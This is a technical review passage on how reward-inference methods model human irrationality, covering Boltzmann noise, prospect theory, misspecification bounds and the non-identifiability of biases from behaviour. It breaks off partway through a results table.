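Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies that scored well but differed from one another. They then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained another network to predict each action from the ones before it. This required the game's reward function but no human data.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models on games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded between pairs of people, in three kitchen layouts called Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In all three, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The policy distribution adapted to each player within a single game of about three minutes and predicted almost as well as a behaviour clone trained on other people's games. Laidlaw and Dragan also show an example from each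 layout in which a player makes the same poor move several times. The policy distribution learns to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a different one.

This is strong evidence that real people make consistent mistakes, but "no better than chance" exaggerates how badly the Boltzmann model handles them. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which means doing nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these, the Boltzmann model predicted better, although still worse than the policy distribution and the clone. Part of its failure was therefore in predicting when people pause. Laidlaw and Dragan also set beta to 10 because lower values produced players who scored almost nothing. Ghosal and colleagues would recommend fitting beta to the real players instead. This might have improved the model's predictions somewhat, but the model still could not have learned from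 a repeated mistake.

They next trained helper programs to work with each model of a person, and tested them with behaviour clones of human players, not real people. Helpers trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three layouts, and approached the scores of helpers trained with a clone. Surprisingly, helpers that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. The advantage may therefore have come from training with more realistic partners rather than from adapting to a particular partner's mistakes.

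*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has since reported Overcooked tests with real human partners. The version of its program that predicted the partner's behaviour and acted accordingly had the highest average score in all five layouts, with a clear advantage in most comparisons. When a soup was ready, for example, the program could predict that the person would serve it and start preparing onions for the next one. These results show that predicting people's behaviour is useful, but the tests did not compare random errors with systematic ones.

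The reward was known throughout Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, so applying their results to reward inference is an extrapolation. They expect a model that predicts people better to infer rewards better too, but left testing this to future work. A model that predicts behaviour poorly can still infer the right goal. The person who insists on route A still arrives at the office, so a computer that kept predicting route B could infer the destination correctly. It would be more likely to make a mistake if it used the same walks to infer how much the person minds a longer journey.

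### Choices that involve risk

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann model with a positive beta always predicts that more people will choose the better one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied risky choices in which most people did the opposite. Their alternative to noisy rationality uses cumulative prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The theory replaces rewards and probabilities with the values that people seem to give them:

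felt value of a gain r = r^q

felt value of a loss of size r = −c × r^q

felt weight of a probability p = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1 ÷ g)

(The full version allows different exponents for gains and losses and adds a rule for outcomes with several levels of reward.) If q is below 1, differences between large rewards feel smaller than they are. If c is above 1, losses matter more than gains, and if g is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are. Kwon and colleagues put the resulting values into the Boltzmann formula, so their model combines systematic bias with noise.

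In one task, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 if it stands but collapses 80% of the time, so it earns 21 on average. With a q of 0.5 and a g of 0.61, the 20% chance of success feels like 26%, 105 points feel like 10.2, and 20 points feel like 4.5. The unstable tower is then worth about 2.7, so the person prefers the stable one.

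Kwon and colleagues first described the task to 50 people online and showed them videos of both towers. Most people chose the stable tower. The researchers measured each model's error by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the predicted proportions are closer to the observed ones. This error was −8.7 for prospect theory and −1.3 for noisy rationality.

They also asked 30 people online what they would do at a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late to return a rental car, which also carried a fine. The questions varied the time limit, the information about the light, and the probability that it would turn red. In every case, most people chose to stop, even when the probability was only 5% and accelerating had the better expected outcome. Across all questions, the error was −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3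 for noisy rationality. All of prospect theory's advantage came from the 5% questions. At 95%, where stopping was the better choice, the models did not differ significantly (p = 0.67).

The majority's choices are more convincing evidence than the size of these differences. Kwon and colleagues measured each model's error on the same choices they fitted it to, and prospect theory has more parameters to adjust. Prospect theory could also have fitted the opposite result, since it favours the unstable tower by 15.7 to 14.0 with the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported (q = 0.88 and g = 0.61). The significance tests seem to count repeated fits of the models instead of people, because the online cup study had 50 participants but its test had 29 degrees of freedom.

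It is also uncertain whether the drivers were making a mistake. Kwon and colleagues counted only the fines, but someone who stops at a yellow light may also care about safety or the law. A computer that attributed this caution to a distorted sense of probability would then miss part of what the driver wanted. When one option had a much better expected outcome, participants chose it 93% of the time, which suggests that they did pay attention to the fines.

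A laboratory study then compared the two models in a real joint task. After ten practice rounds, ten people stacked cups with a robot that used each model in turn, with encouragement to earn as many points as possible. They built the stable tower in 75% of the test rounds. With the noisy-rational model, the robot predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. When the robot used prospect theory, people finished faster (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance, although the second result is borderline (t(9) = 2.24).

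This is the most direct comparison of a noise model with a bias model in joint work with real people, and the bias model did better. However, each person had only two test rounds. The robot also knew the rewards and probabilities in advance, so it only had to predict choices, which is easier than inferring an unknown reward from them.

A more physical experiment suggests that people also differ in how they handle risk. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had ten people hold a robot's handle and try to reach a target 25 cm away within half a second. The robot either pushed them towards the target or pulled them to the left. A screen showed the probability of a pull, from 10% to 90%, and each person decided whether to relax or brace. Some people braced more often when a pull was more likely, while others braced almost regardless of the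 probability.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that people can perceive probabilities inaccurately, but it might also reflect how much they minded the effort of bracing. In their model, success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and bracing subtracts some amount C. Bracing is worthwhile whenever twice the probability of a pull is greater than C, so someone with a C below 0.2 should brace even at 10%, without misperceiving the probability. Failures also prolonged the task, because each set of trials continued until the person had succeeded ten times. A computer that observed only whether people braced could not distinguish those who always braced because they feared the pull too much from those who did so because they found the effort easy.

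Research on inferring rewards from risky choices, rather than just predicting those choices, has so far relied on simulation. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated people who compared a robot's possible movements through a crowd, where collisions were rare but serious. One learner assumed that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. A second estimated the reward and the parameters of prospect theory together. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, the second learner chose better actions in new scenes, and the first learner's regret stayed higher even with more comparisons. When the simulated people used true probabilities, the first learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested either learner with real people.

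## How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

In most experiments on shared control and joint tasks, researchers told people what to aim for. The results show that people repeat their mistakes, but not how wrong the inferred reward becomes when the computer's model of the person is wrong. Measuring that requires a true reward for comparison, so the evidence comes mainly from simulated people and from proofs. In some simulations, using a wrong model was worse than having no data, while other work suggests that small modelling errors usually do little harm. There are also proofs that even the tiniest errors can reverse the inferred reward.

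### Scoring an inferred reward

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers can't choose which biases a volunteer has. Researchers also can't check an inferred reward against a volunteer's real one, since biases may also distort what people report about their preferences.

They scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the computer gives to the true reward. The log loss is 0 if the computer is certain of the true reward, 0.69 if it gives it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. It has no upper limit, so confident mistakes can produce very large losses. In the canteen example, ten choices by the myopic person produced odds of about 4,000 to 1 against the true reward, which is a log loss of about 8.3. If the computer had ignored the choices and kept its even odds, its log loss would have been 0.69.

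The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two randomly chosen states. Leaving any of three states gave a reward, and each reward had four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. If all 64 are equally probable at the start, the score for never updating the prior is log 64, or 4.16. The test calculated the exact posterior after 3, 15 or 30 observed actions, which ruled out approximation error.

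### When the Boltzmann model is worse than no data

Chan and colleagues compared reward inference that used the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10. The Boltzmann assumption made inference much worse, sometimes worse than keeping the prior. This harm was also far larger than the differences between biases when each was modelled correctly. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

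In one example, a person on a 5 by 5 grid can reach a nearby reward or a more distant one, but plans at most four steps ahead and so ignores the distant one. They walk to the nearby reward even if it is much smaller. A Boltzmann person would do that only if the nearby reward were almost as large as the distant one, so the computer infers that it is.

The computer did not always need an exact model. In many cases, though not all, it inferred the reward much better than the Boltzmann computer when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when its model had the wrong kind of myopia, for example when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the model used a low discount factor. An engineer might therefore benefit from knowing that someone is short-sighted without measuring how short-sighted they are, but the engineer still has to find out which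 type of bias the person has.

### Biased people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, if the computer models the bias correctly. Noise alone can have this effect. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth some positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second option, so the computer never learns the number. A Boltzmann person with a beta of 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the computer can infer the number from how often they make mistakes.

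Chan and colleagues use this to prove that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour. The proof assumes that the computer has the person's exact choice probabilities, and estimating these could take a great deal of data. To tell a value of 10 from a value of 11, the computer would have to distinguish a rate of one mistake in about 22,000 choices from one in about 60,000.

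Systematic bias can help in a similar way. In one version of the grid, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a closer reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person detours around the hole to the larger reward in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead settles for the closer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so their route reveals its value.

In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which 30 actions revealed more than a rational person's would. Optimism with an omega of 3.16 was the most informative. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Chan and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they tested only the best strength of each bias, which favours the biased people. This shows only that some biases can be informative. In the canteen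 example, by contrast, the myopic person's lunches revealed very little, even under a correct model.

In the driving task, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane containing two slower cars. There were four candidate weights for how much the driver valued keeping up speed, so leaving the prior unchanged would score log 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
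| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight, so this behaviour revealed almost nothing about the weight. The more myopic drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The scores match what we would expect if the computer learned from this only whether the weight was above some threshold. If the threshold divides the four weights into two pairs, the computer has even odds between two weights, for a log loss of 0.693. If it separates one weight from the other three, the average log loss is three quarters of log 3, or 0.824.

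The computer also had each driver's exact planning horizon. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act myopically when demonstrating a task so that robots learn more from them, although the informative demonstration in this case was driving off the road.

### A fixed beta and a fitted one

These results seem to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that the Boltzmann model often works well for biased people. Much of the difference probably comes from beta. Ghosal and colleagues fitted it to each simulated person, while Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 when they assumed the wrong model. A high beta makes the computer treat nearly every action as deliberate.

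In the canteen example, if the computer assumes a beta of 10 instead of 2 and the person behaves in the same way, the log loss after ten choices is about 50 instead of 8.3. With a beta of 0, the best non-negative value for this person, the log loss would stay at 0.69.

The simulated people also differed between the two studies. Chan and colleagues' formulas for the systematic biases keep the ordinary maximum over actions, so a biased person always takes the action that seems best and repeats the same mistake whenever the situation recurs. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who had biases but also made random errors, with a beta of 1, and a noise model can describe the random errors correctly.

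The two studies also used different measures, log loss and regret. Log loss depends on how much probability the computer gives to the true reward function, while regret depends on the behaviour that follows from the inferred reward. A computer that assigns probability 1 to the cup being worth 9 when it is worth 10 has infinite log loss, but no regret if it still fetches the cup.

Chan and colleagues did not test a fitted beta, so their results do not show how much fitting it would have reduced the damage. Both studies still suggest that knowing the person's bias usually helps, since Ghosal and colleagues' oracle often did better than the fitted Boltzmann model.

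### Measuring the error in the model

Hong and colleagues asked whether a more accurate model of a person always leads to a more accurate reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions. If p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability that the model gives it, then

KL divergence = the sum over actions of p(a) × log(p(a) ÷ q(a))

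This is how much log-probability the model loses per action, on average, compared with a model that has the person's probabilities right. It is 0 if the two match and infinite if the person sometimes takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability.

A smaller divergence between the person's behaviour and the computer's predictions can accompany a worse mistake about the reward. Suppose the person who wants the cup pushes left 73% of the time, while a computer that assumes a beta of 5 predicts 99.3%. The divergence is 0.73 × log(0.73 ÷ 0.993) + 0.27 × log(0.27 ÷ 0.007), or about 0.77, but the computer will eventually infer the right object. Now suppose the computer correctly assumes a beta of 1, but the person thinks the joystick works in reverse. The person pushes left 27% of the time and the computer predicts 73%. The divergence is only 0.46, yet the computer will infer the wrong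 object.

Hong and colleagues use two versions of this measure. The worst-case divergence is its largest value across all states and reward functions. The weighted divergence is its average over the states the person visits, calculated for the person's true reward.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to push a lever. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom maximum likelihood gives a badly wrong reward. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of rewards allows, even though every action in the data is the one to which that person gives the highest probability density.

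In their example, a person chooses one number between 0 and 1. The reward depends on an unknown parameter, theta. Low numbers earn more if theta is near 0, and high numbers earn more if it is near 1. The person's theta is almost 0, but they overrate a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion, so they choose 1. From that one choice, the computer infers that theta is about 1.

The divergence is small because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow. If it were 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the person would choose a number inside it less than once in a million times. The proof therefore assumes that the person's peculiarities lie exactly where the data are, and that the data are very unlike the person's usual behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their theorem rules out a guarantee based on divergence alone, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary biases cause such failures.

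### A limit on the damage

Their positive result adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. It can then have only one peak, so an action that has become less attractive as the parameter rises cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would identify a unique true reward from the data. Under these assumptions,

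expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × the weighted divergence

With unlimited data, the computer infers the reward under which its model predicts the person best. Because of the curvature, the model predicts worse by at least (c ÷ 2) × d² per action under a reward at distance d from the inferred one. The divergence is how far the model's predictions under the true reward fall short of perfect, so they cannot be worse than its predictions under the inferred reward by more than the divergence. When d is the distance to the true reward, (c ÷ 2) × d² is therefore at most the divergence, which rearranges to the formula.

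In the arm example, let w, the reward for a left push, lie between −1 and 1. At a beta of 1, the smallest curvature in that range is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. For the person with the reversed joystick, the formula limits the squared error to (2 ÷ 0.197) × 0.46, or about 4.7. The actual squared error is 4, because the computer infers −1 when the truth is 1. The limit is correct but rules nothing out, since the squared error can't exceed 4 anywhere in that range.

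Hong and colleagues also give an example where log-concavity fails. In a 3 by 3 grid, moving up from the centre is worth theta or 10 − theta, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best choice if theta is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As theta rises, the probability of moving up falls and then rises again, so an upward move does not reveal whether theta is low or high. The person in this example is nearly optimal, so log-concavity can fail without any unusual bias. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without realising it.

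### What the bound says about particular biases

To apply the result to a bias, one needs to know how much divergence the bias causes. Hong and colleagues give upper limits for people who apply the soft Bellman equation with the wrong inputs. Let A be the number of actions, R the largest possible reward, and gamma the discount factor. For a person with false internal dynamics,

divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × (transition error) ÷ (1 − gamma)²

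The transition error is found by adding up the differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of each next state, and taking the largest total for any state and action. For a myopic person,

divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × (difference between the discount factors) ÷ ((1 − computer's gamma) × (1 − person's gamma))

Both limits grow in proportion to the error, so they shrink to zero as the model improves, but they can be large even when the error is modest. For example, if a person believes that a move works 95% of the time and the computer assumes 90%, the transition error is 0.1. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on the divergence is then 80.

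For comparison, the divergence between anyone's behaviour and a model that predicts purely random choices among four actions is at most log 4, or 1.39. The false-dynamics formula guarantees a smaller divergence than that only if the transition error is below about 0.002. The myopia formula gives a limit of 40 if the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the computer assumes 0.9. Multiplying these limits by 2 ÷ c gives the limits on the reward error. The real errors may be far smaller, but these formulas cannot show that they are.

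### Tests with simulated people and a human clone

Hong and colleagues therefore measured the errors directly. Their simulated person crossed one of three grids towards a goal worth 3, but could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or get trapped in lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The computer was given everything except the value of the goal, which it had to choose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

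Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move and headed for the dangerous goal too readily. Others were myopic and preferred the waypoint. With both biases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value. One grid was much more sensitive to false beliefs about movement than the others, but the divergence also rose faster in that grid. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

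They repeated the test in Lunar Lander, where the computer had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. One kind of simulated pilot had a false idea of how strongly the engines accelerated the craft sideways, and another had not finished learning to fly. Again, the error in the inferred position grew gradually as the model of the pilot became less accurate.

In the final test, ten people played a version of the game with simple controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a single behaviour clone on all their flights. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which resembles the error that Reddy and colleagues inferred from their own players. Hong and colleagues then inferred the position using models that mixed the clone with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as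 the model came closer to the clone, with no sudden failures.

This is encouraging, but the test is easier than the problem engineers face. Each better model contained more of the exact policy that produced the data, whereas an engineer trying to improve a model might add the wrong bias or correct only one of several. The clone also averages ten people, so it may hide individual habits. In every test, the computer had to infer only one number within a known range.

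### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

A less optimistic answer comes from Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023. Instead of measuring how far the model is from the person, they ask which errors leave the conclusions intact. Let f(R) be the policy that the computer expects from someone with reward function R, and let g(R) be the policy that such a person really follows. The model is robust to the error if

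whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

The definition requires any reward that explains the person's behaviour under the computer's model to be as good as the true one, whatever reward function the person has. It also requires that the model can explain whatever the person does, and that the computer would infer an equivalent reward if the model were correct. The definition assumes unlimited data, so chance does not affect the result.

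Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. The results for the Boltzmann model with ordinary Q-values are as follows:

| Error | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beta | Tolerated | Tolerated |
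| Any other error that leaves the best action the most likely one for every reward | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
| Wrong discount factor | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |

A wrong beta does little harm in this model because, as in the arm example, changing beta only rescales the inferred reward. The damage that Ghosal and colleagues found from setting beta too high disappears when data is unlimited and the reward's scale is not fixed.

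The second row gives the best argument for the noise model in any of this work. However a person departs from the Boltzmann formula, the computer will still learn which action is best for them, as long as they choose it more often than any other. Suppose a person picks the best of three objects 60% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 10%. The computer correctly infers which object they like most, but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

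The person steering towards a single cup passes this test, unlike the myopic person in the canteen. But the definition covers every possible reward, including those under which both would fail, so a wrong discount factor is not tolerable even under the weaker standard.

The model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification. Skalse and Abate place the maximum-causal-entropy model somewhere between it and the Boltzmann-rational model, since a person who follows maximum causal entropy may prefer a slightly worse action that keeps more options open.

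### Small errors and reversed preferences

The 2022 results require exact equivalence, so they could have overstated the effect of a wrong human model. Skalse and Abate expected that using a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91 might produce a reward that was slightly wrong but good enough. They returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a measure of distance.

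STARC measures the distance between two reward functions. It first removes any part of each function that cannot affect how it ranks policies, such as the added function of the state that Rawat and Rust describe. It then rescales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. A small result guarantees that acting on one reward function instead of the other cannot lose much reward, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies.

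By this measure, the Boltzmann model still tolerates any error in beta. But if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. These results also apply to the perfect-rationality and maximum-causal-entropy models.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can distort the inferred reward a lot when large rewards almost cancel. Suppose a person can borrow 901 now if they repay 1,000 one step later, and their discount factor is 0.9. The loan is worth 901 − 900 = 1 to them, so with a beta of 1 they accept it 73% of the time. A program that uses a discount factor of 0.91 values the same loan at 901 − 910 = −9. It can fit the person's behaviour by adding a reward of 10 for the act of borrowing. If it then chose on their behalf, it would accept a loan of 447 with a repayment of 500 one step later, which it values at 2 but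 which is worth −3 to the person.

The mistake grows with the size of the loan, so if the sums are unlimited, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Errors in transition probabilities cause the same problem with gambles. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 has an expected value of zero at even odds, but 20 if the chance of winning is 51%.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy. Suppose the reward for a left push is 0.01, so the person pushes left 50.25% of the time. If the computer's model or data are off by half a percentage point, it may infer −0.01 and conclude that the person wants the opposite. Skalse and Abate accept that this case is not very worrying, because few people are so close to indifferent. But they prove that requiring rewards to have a certain overall size does not solve the problem, because a reward function can be large and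 still consist almost entirely of parts that never affect a decision.

### Why the verdicts differ

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible because they address different questions. One difference is how they measure error in the reward. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the parameters, which makes rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a left push almost identical (0.0004) and rewards of 1 and 100 very far apart. Skalse and Abate use STARC, which gives the first pair the maximum distance of 1 and the second pair a distance of 0.

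Skalse and Abate argue that squared distance is the wrong measure because it can be tiny when two reward functions recommend opposite behaviour. This objection is fair if a machine will maximise the inferred reward. But STARC, the measure they use instead, does not account for how much is at stake. Someone who gains 0.01 from a left push loses very little if the machine gets their preference backwards, yet STARC treats that as the worst possible error.

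A more important difference is which reward functions the computer has to consider. The negative results for discount factors and transition probabilities allow any reward function, including those with huge sums that nearly cancel. Hong and colleagues' tests gave the computer the form of the reward and left one number to infer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the result about discount factors can fail when only one transition carries a reward, because discounting then doesn't affect which policies are best. A slightly wrong model is therefore much less risky when engineers already know most of the reward function, but reward inference is most useful when they know too little to write it themselves.

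Skalse and Abate's analysis is also worst-case, so a single pair of badly mismatched reward functions is enough for a model to fail. They show that this standard can be relaxed if the true reward very probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple reward functions, and the computer prefers rewards in that set. A guarantee for the set then holds with the same high probability, though anyone relying on it must still justify the restriction. Hong and colleagues avoid many of the bad pairs by assuming that the right model identifies a unique reward, an assumption Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

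Neither side claims that a small modelling error is harmless in general, since Hong and colleagues' own first theorem rules that out. Both also agree that better models can help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment of the same mathematics, cites Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that reducing the error in the human model reduces the error in the inferred reward.

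How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate point out that if a robot only needs to imitate someone, the reward does not have to match the person's real aims as long as it improves the imitation. A robot that repeats a task in the same setting can often use a reward whose errors never show up in that setting. The reward must be much more accurate if a machine will use it to make new decisions for the person, like the computer that took out the second loan. For that purpose, Skalse and Abate recommend examining the learned reward before relying on it, combining behaviour with other evidence, and choosing actions with methods that allow for errors in the reward.

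## Whether a person's biases can be learned from behaviour

If a wrong model of a person leads to a wrong reward, a natural remedy is to learn the right model from the same behaviour. The computer must then infer both the reward function and what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the planner. The planner is the rule by which a person gets from a reward function to a policy, and it includes their biases as well as their good sense. The Boltzmann model with a particular beta is one planner, and a model of a procrastinator is another. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of behaviour can separate the planner from the reward without further assumptions.

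### Three explanations for the same push

Suppose a person at the joystick always pushes left. Each of these descriptions fits their behaviour perfectly:

| Person | Reward for left | Reward for right | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "push left", whatever the rewards |

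A machine that took over the joystick should push left for the rational person and right for the anti-rational one, while the indifferent person would not care which way it pushed. The behaviour gives no evidence against the anti-rational description, though few people would take that description seriously.

More observations would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the computer already has the person's full policy, meaning the action they would take in every state, and all three descriptions still fit it. The person could be rational, with a reward of 1 for the action they take in each state and 0 for the others. They could be anti-rational, with the sign of every reward reversed. Or they could be indifferent to reward and follow the whole policy as a fixed rule. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces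 that policy.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Rawat and Rust describe, where several reward functions fit the behaviour even when the planner is known. In their case, watching a rational person in environments with different transition probabilities can reduce the ambiguity. But this cannot distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward, since the two act alike in every environment.

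Hedging does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. If each push can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst loss on one push is 2. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin still loses 1 on average if one push is worth 1 and the other −1.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

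When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A preference for short programs overcomes many similar impossibility results, but not this one.

If a planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour, a program that outputs both needs only a little more code to apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any explanation of it. Conversely, a program that outputs the policy needs only a little more code to output any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation.

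However complicated the true explanation is, another explanation of almost the same length also fits the behaviour, and in it the person wants exactly the opposite. This alternative negates the reward function and adds a second negation inside the planner, so the behaviour stays the same.

How close the explanations are in length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation took a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which simple operations such as negation take little code. Even a small difference in length could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. But the right explanation may not be the shorter one, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long.

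Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to record the strength of each bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable explanation would need a number for each. The indifferent person's planner needs only the policy. Their claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and the result about the twin does not rely on it.

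### What else could settle the question

The theorem does not rule out using general assumptions about people. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. An engineer could build some of them into the computer. Assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational is enough to rule out the twin with the opposite reward. Noisy rationality is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. The theorem is not an argument against it in particular, because anyone who replaces it has to assume something else.

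Such assumptions are hard to check, and people do not always share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Assuming only that everyone has the same planner would not help either, because everyone could be anti-rational.

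Tasks with known goals are more promising, and Reddy and colleagues used them to learn what people believed about the controls. A person who pushes left when an experimenter asks for the cup on the left, then right when asked for the bottle on the right, is neither anti-rational nor following the rule "push left". This works only if the person has adopted the experimenter's goals. The computer must also assume that people plan the same way when they pursue their own goals, since a planner could be rational for every reward tested and behave arbitrarily for others.

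What people say they want is also evidence. Speech is a kind of behaviour, so an anti-rational person who wanted the bottle would presumably ask for the cup. To use this evidence, the computer therefore has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their preferences, which is easier to accept than assuming that their every action is nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. Such statements are therefore not conclusive, but they can still be useful evidence.

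It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged his hand by the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged his hand by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check which estimate it used. With a human brain, we would first have to work out what its internal signals mean.

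### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a few of these assumptions work in practice. They represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers carry out approximate Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any input or weight would alter the output. Given the rewards, the computer can adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's actions. Once the weights are learned, it can keep them fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

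Throughout, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They combined this with either of two further assumptions:

- The computer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to rational. The computer first trains the network to imitate a simulated rational person, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour.

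The demonstrators were all simulated agents that moved around random 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One was rational, one was myopic, one was overconfident about the results of its moves, one was underconfident about them, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one Naive and one Sophisticated. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making 12 in all. The computer received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. When it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of these, it learned the planner from them and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

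For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate a rational or a Boltzmann person and then used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. The scores below show how much of the maximum reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward:

| Demonstrator | Assume rational | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, person nearly rational |
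|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
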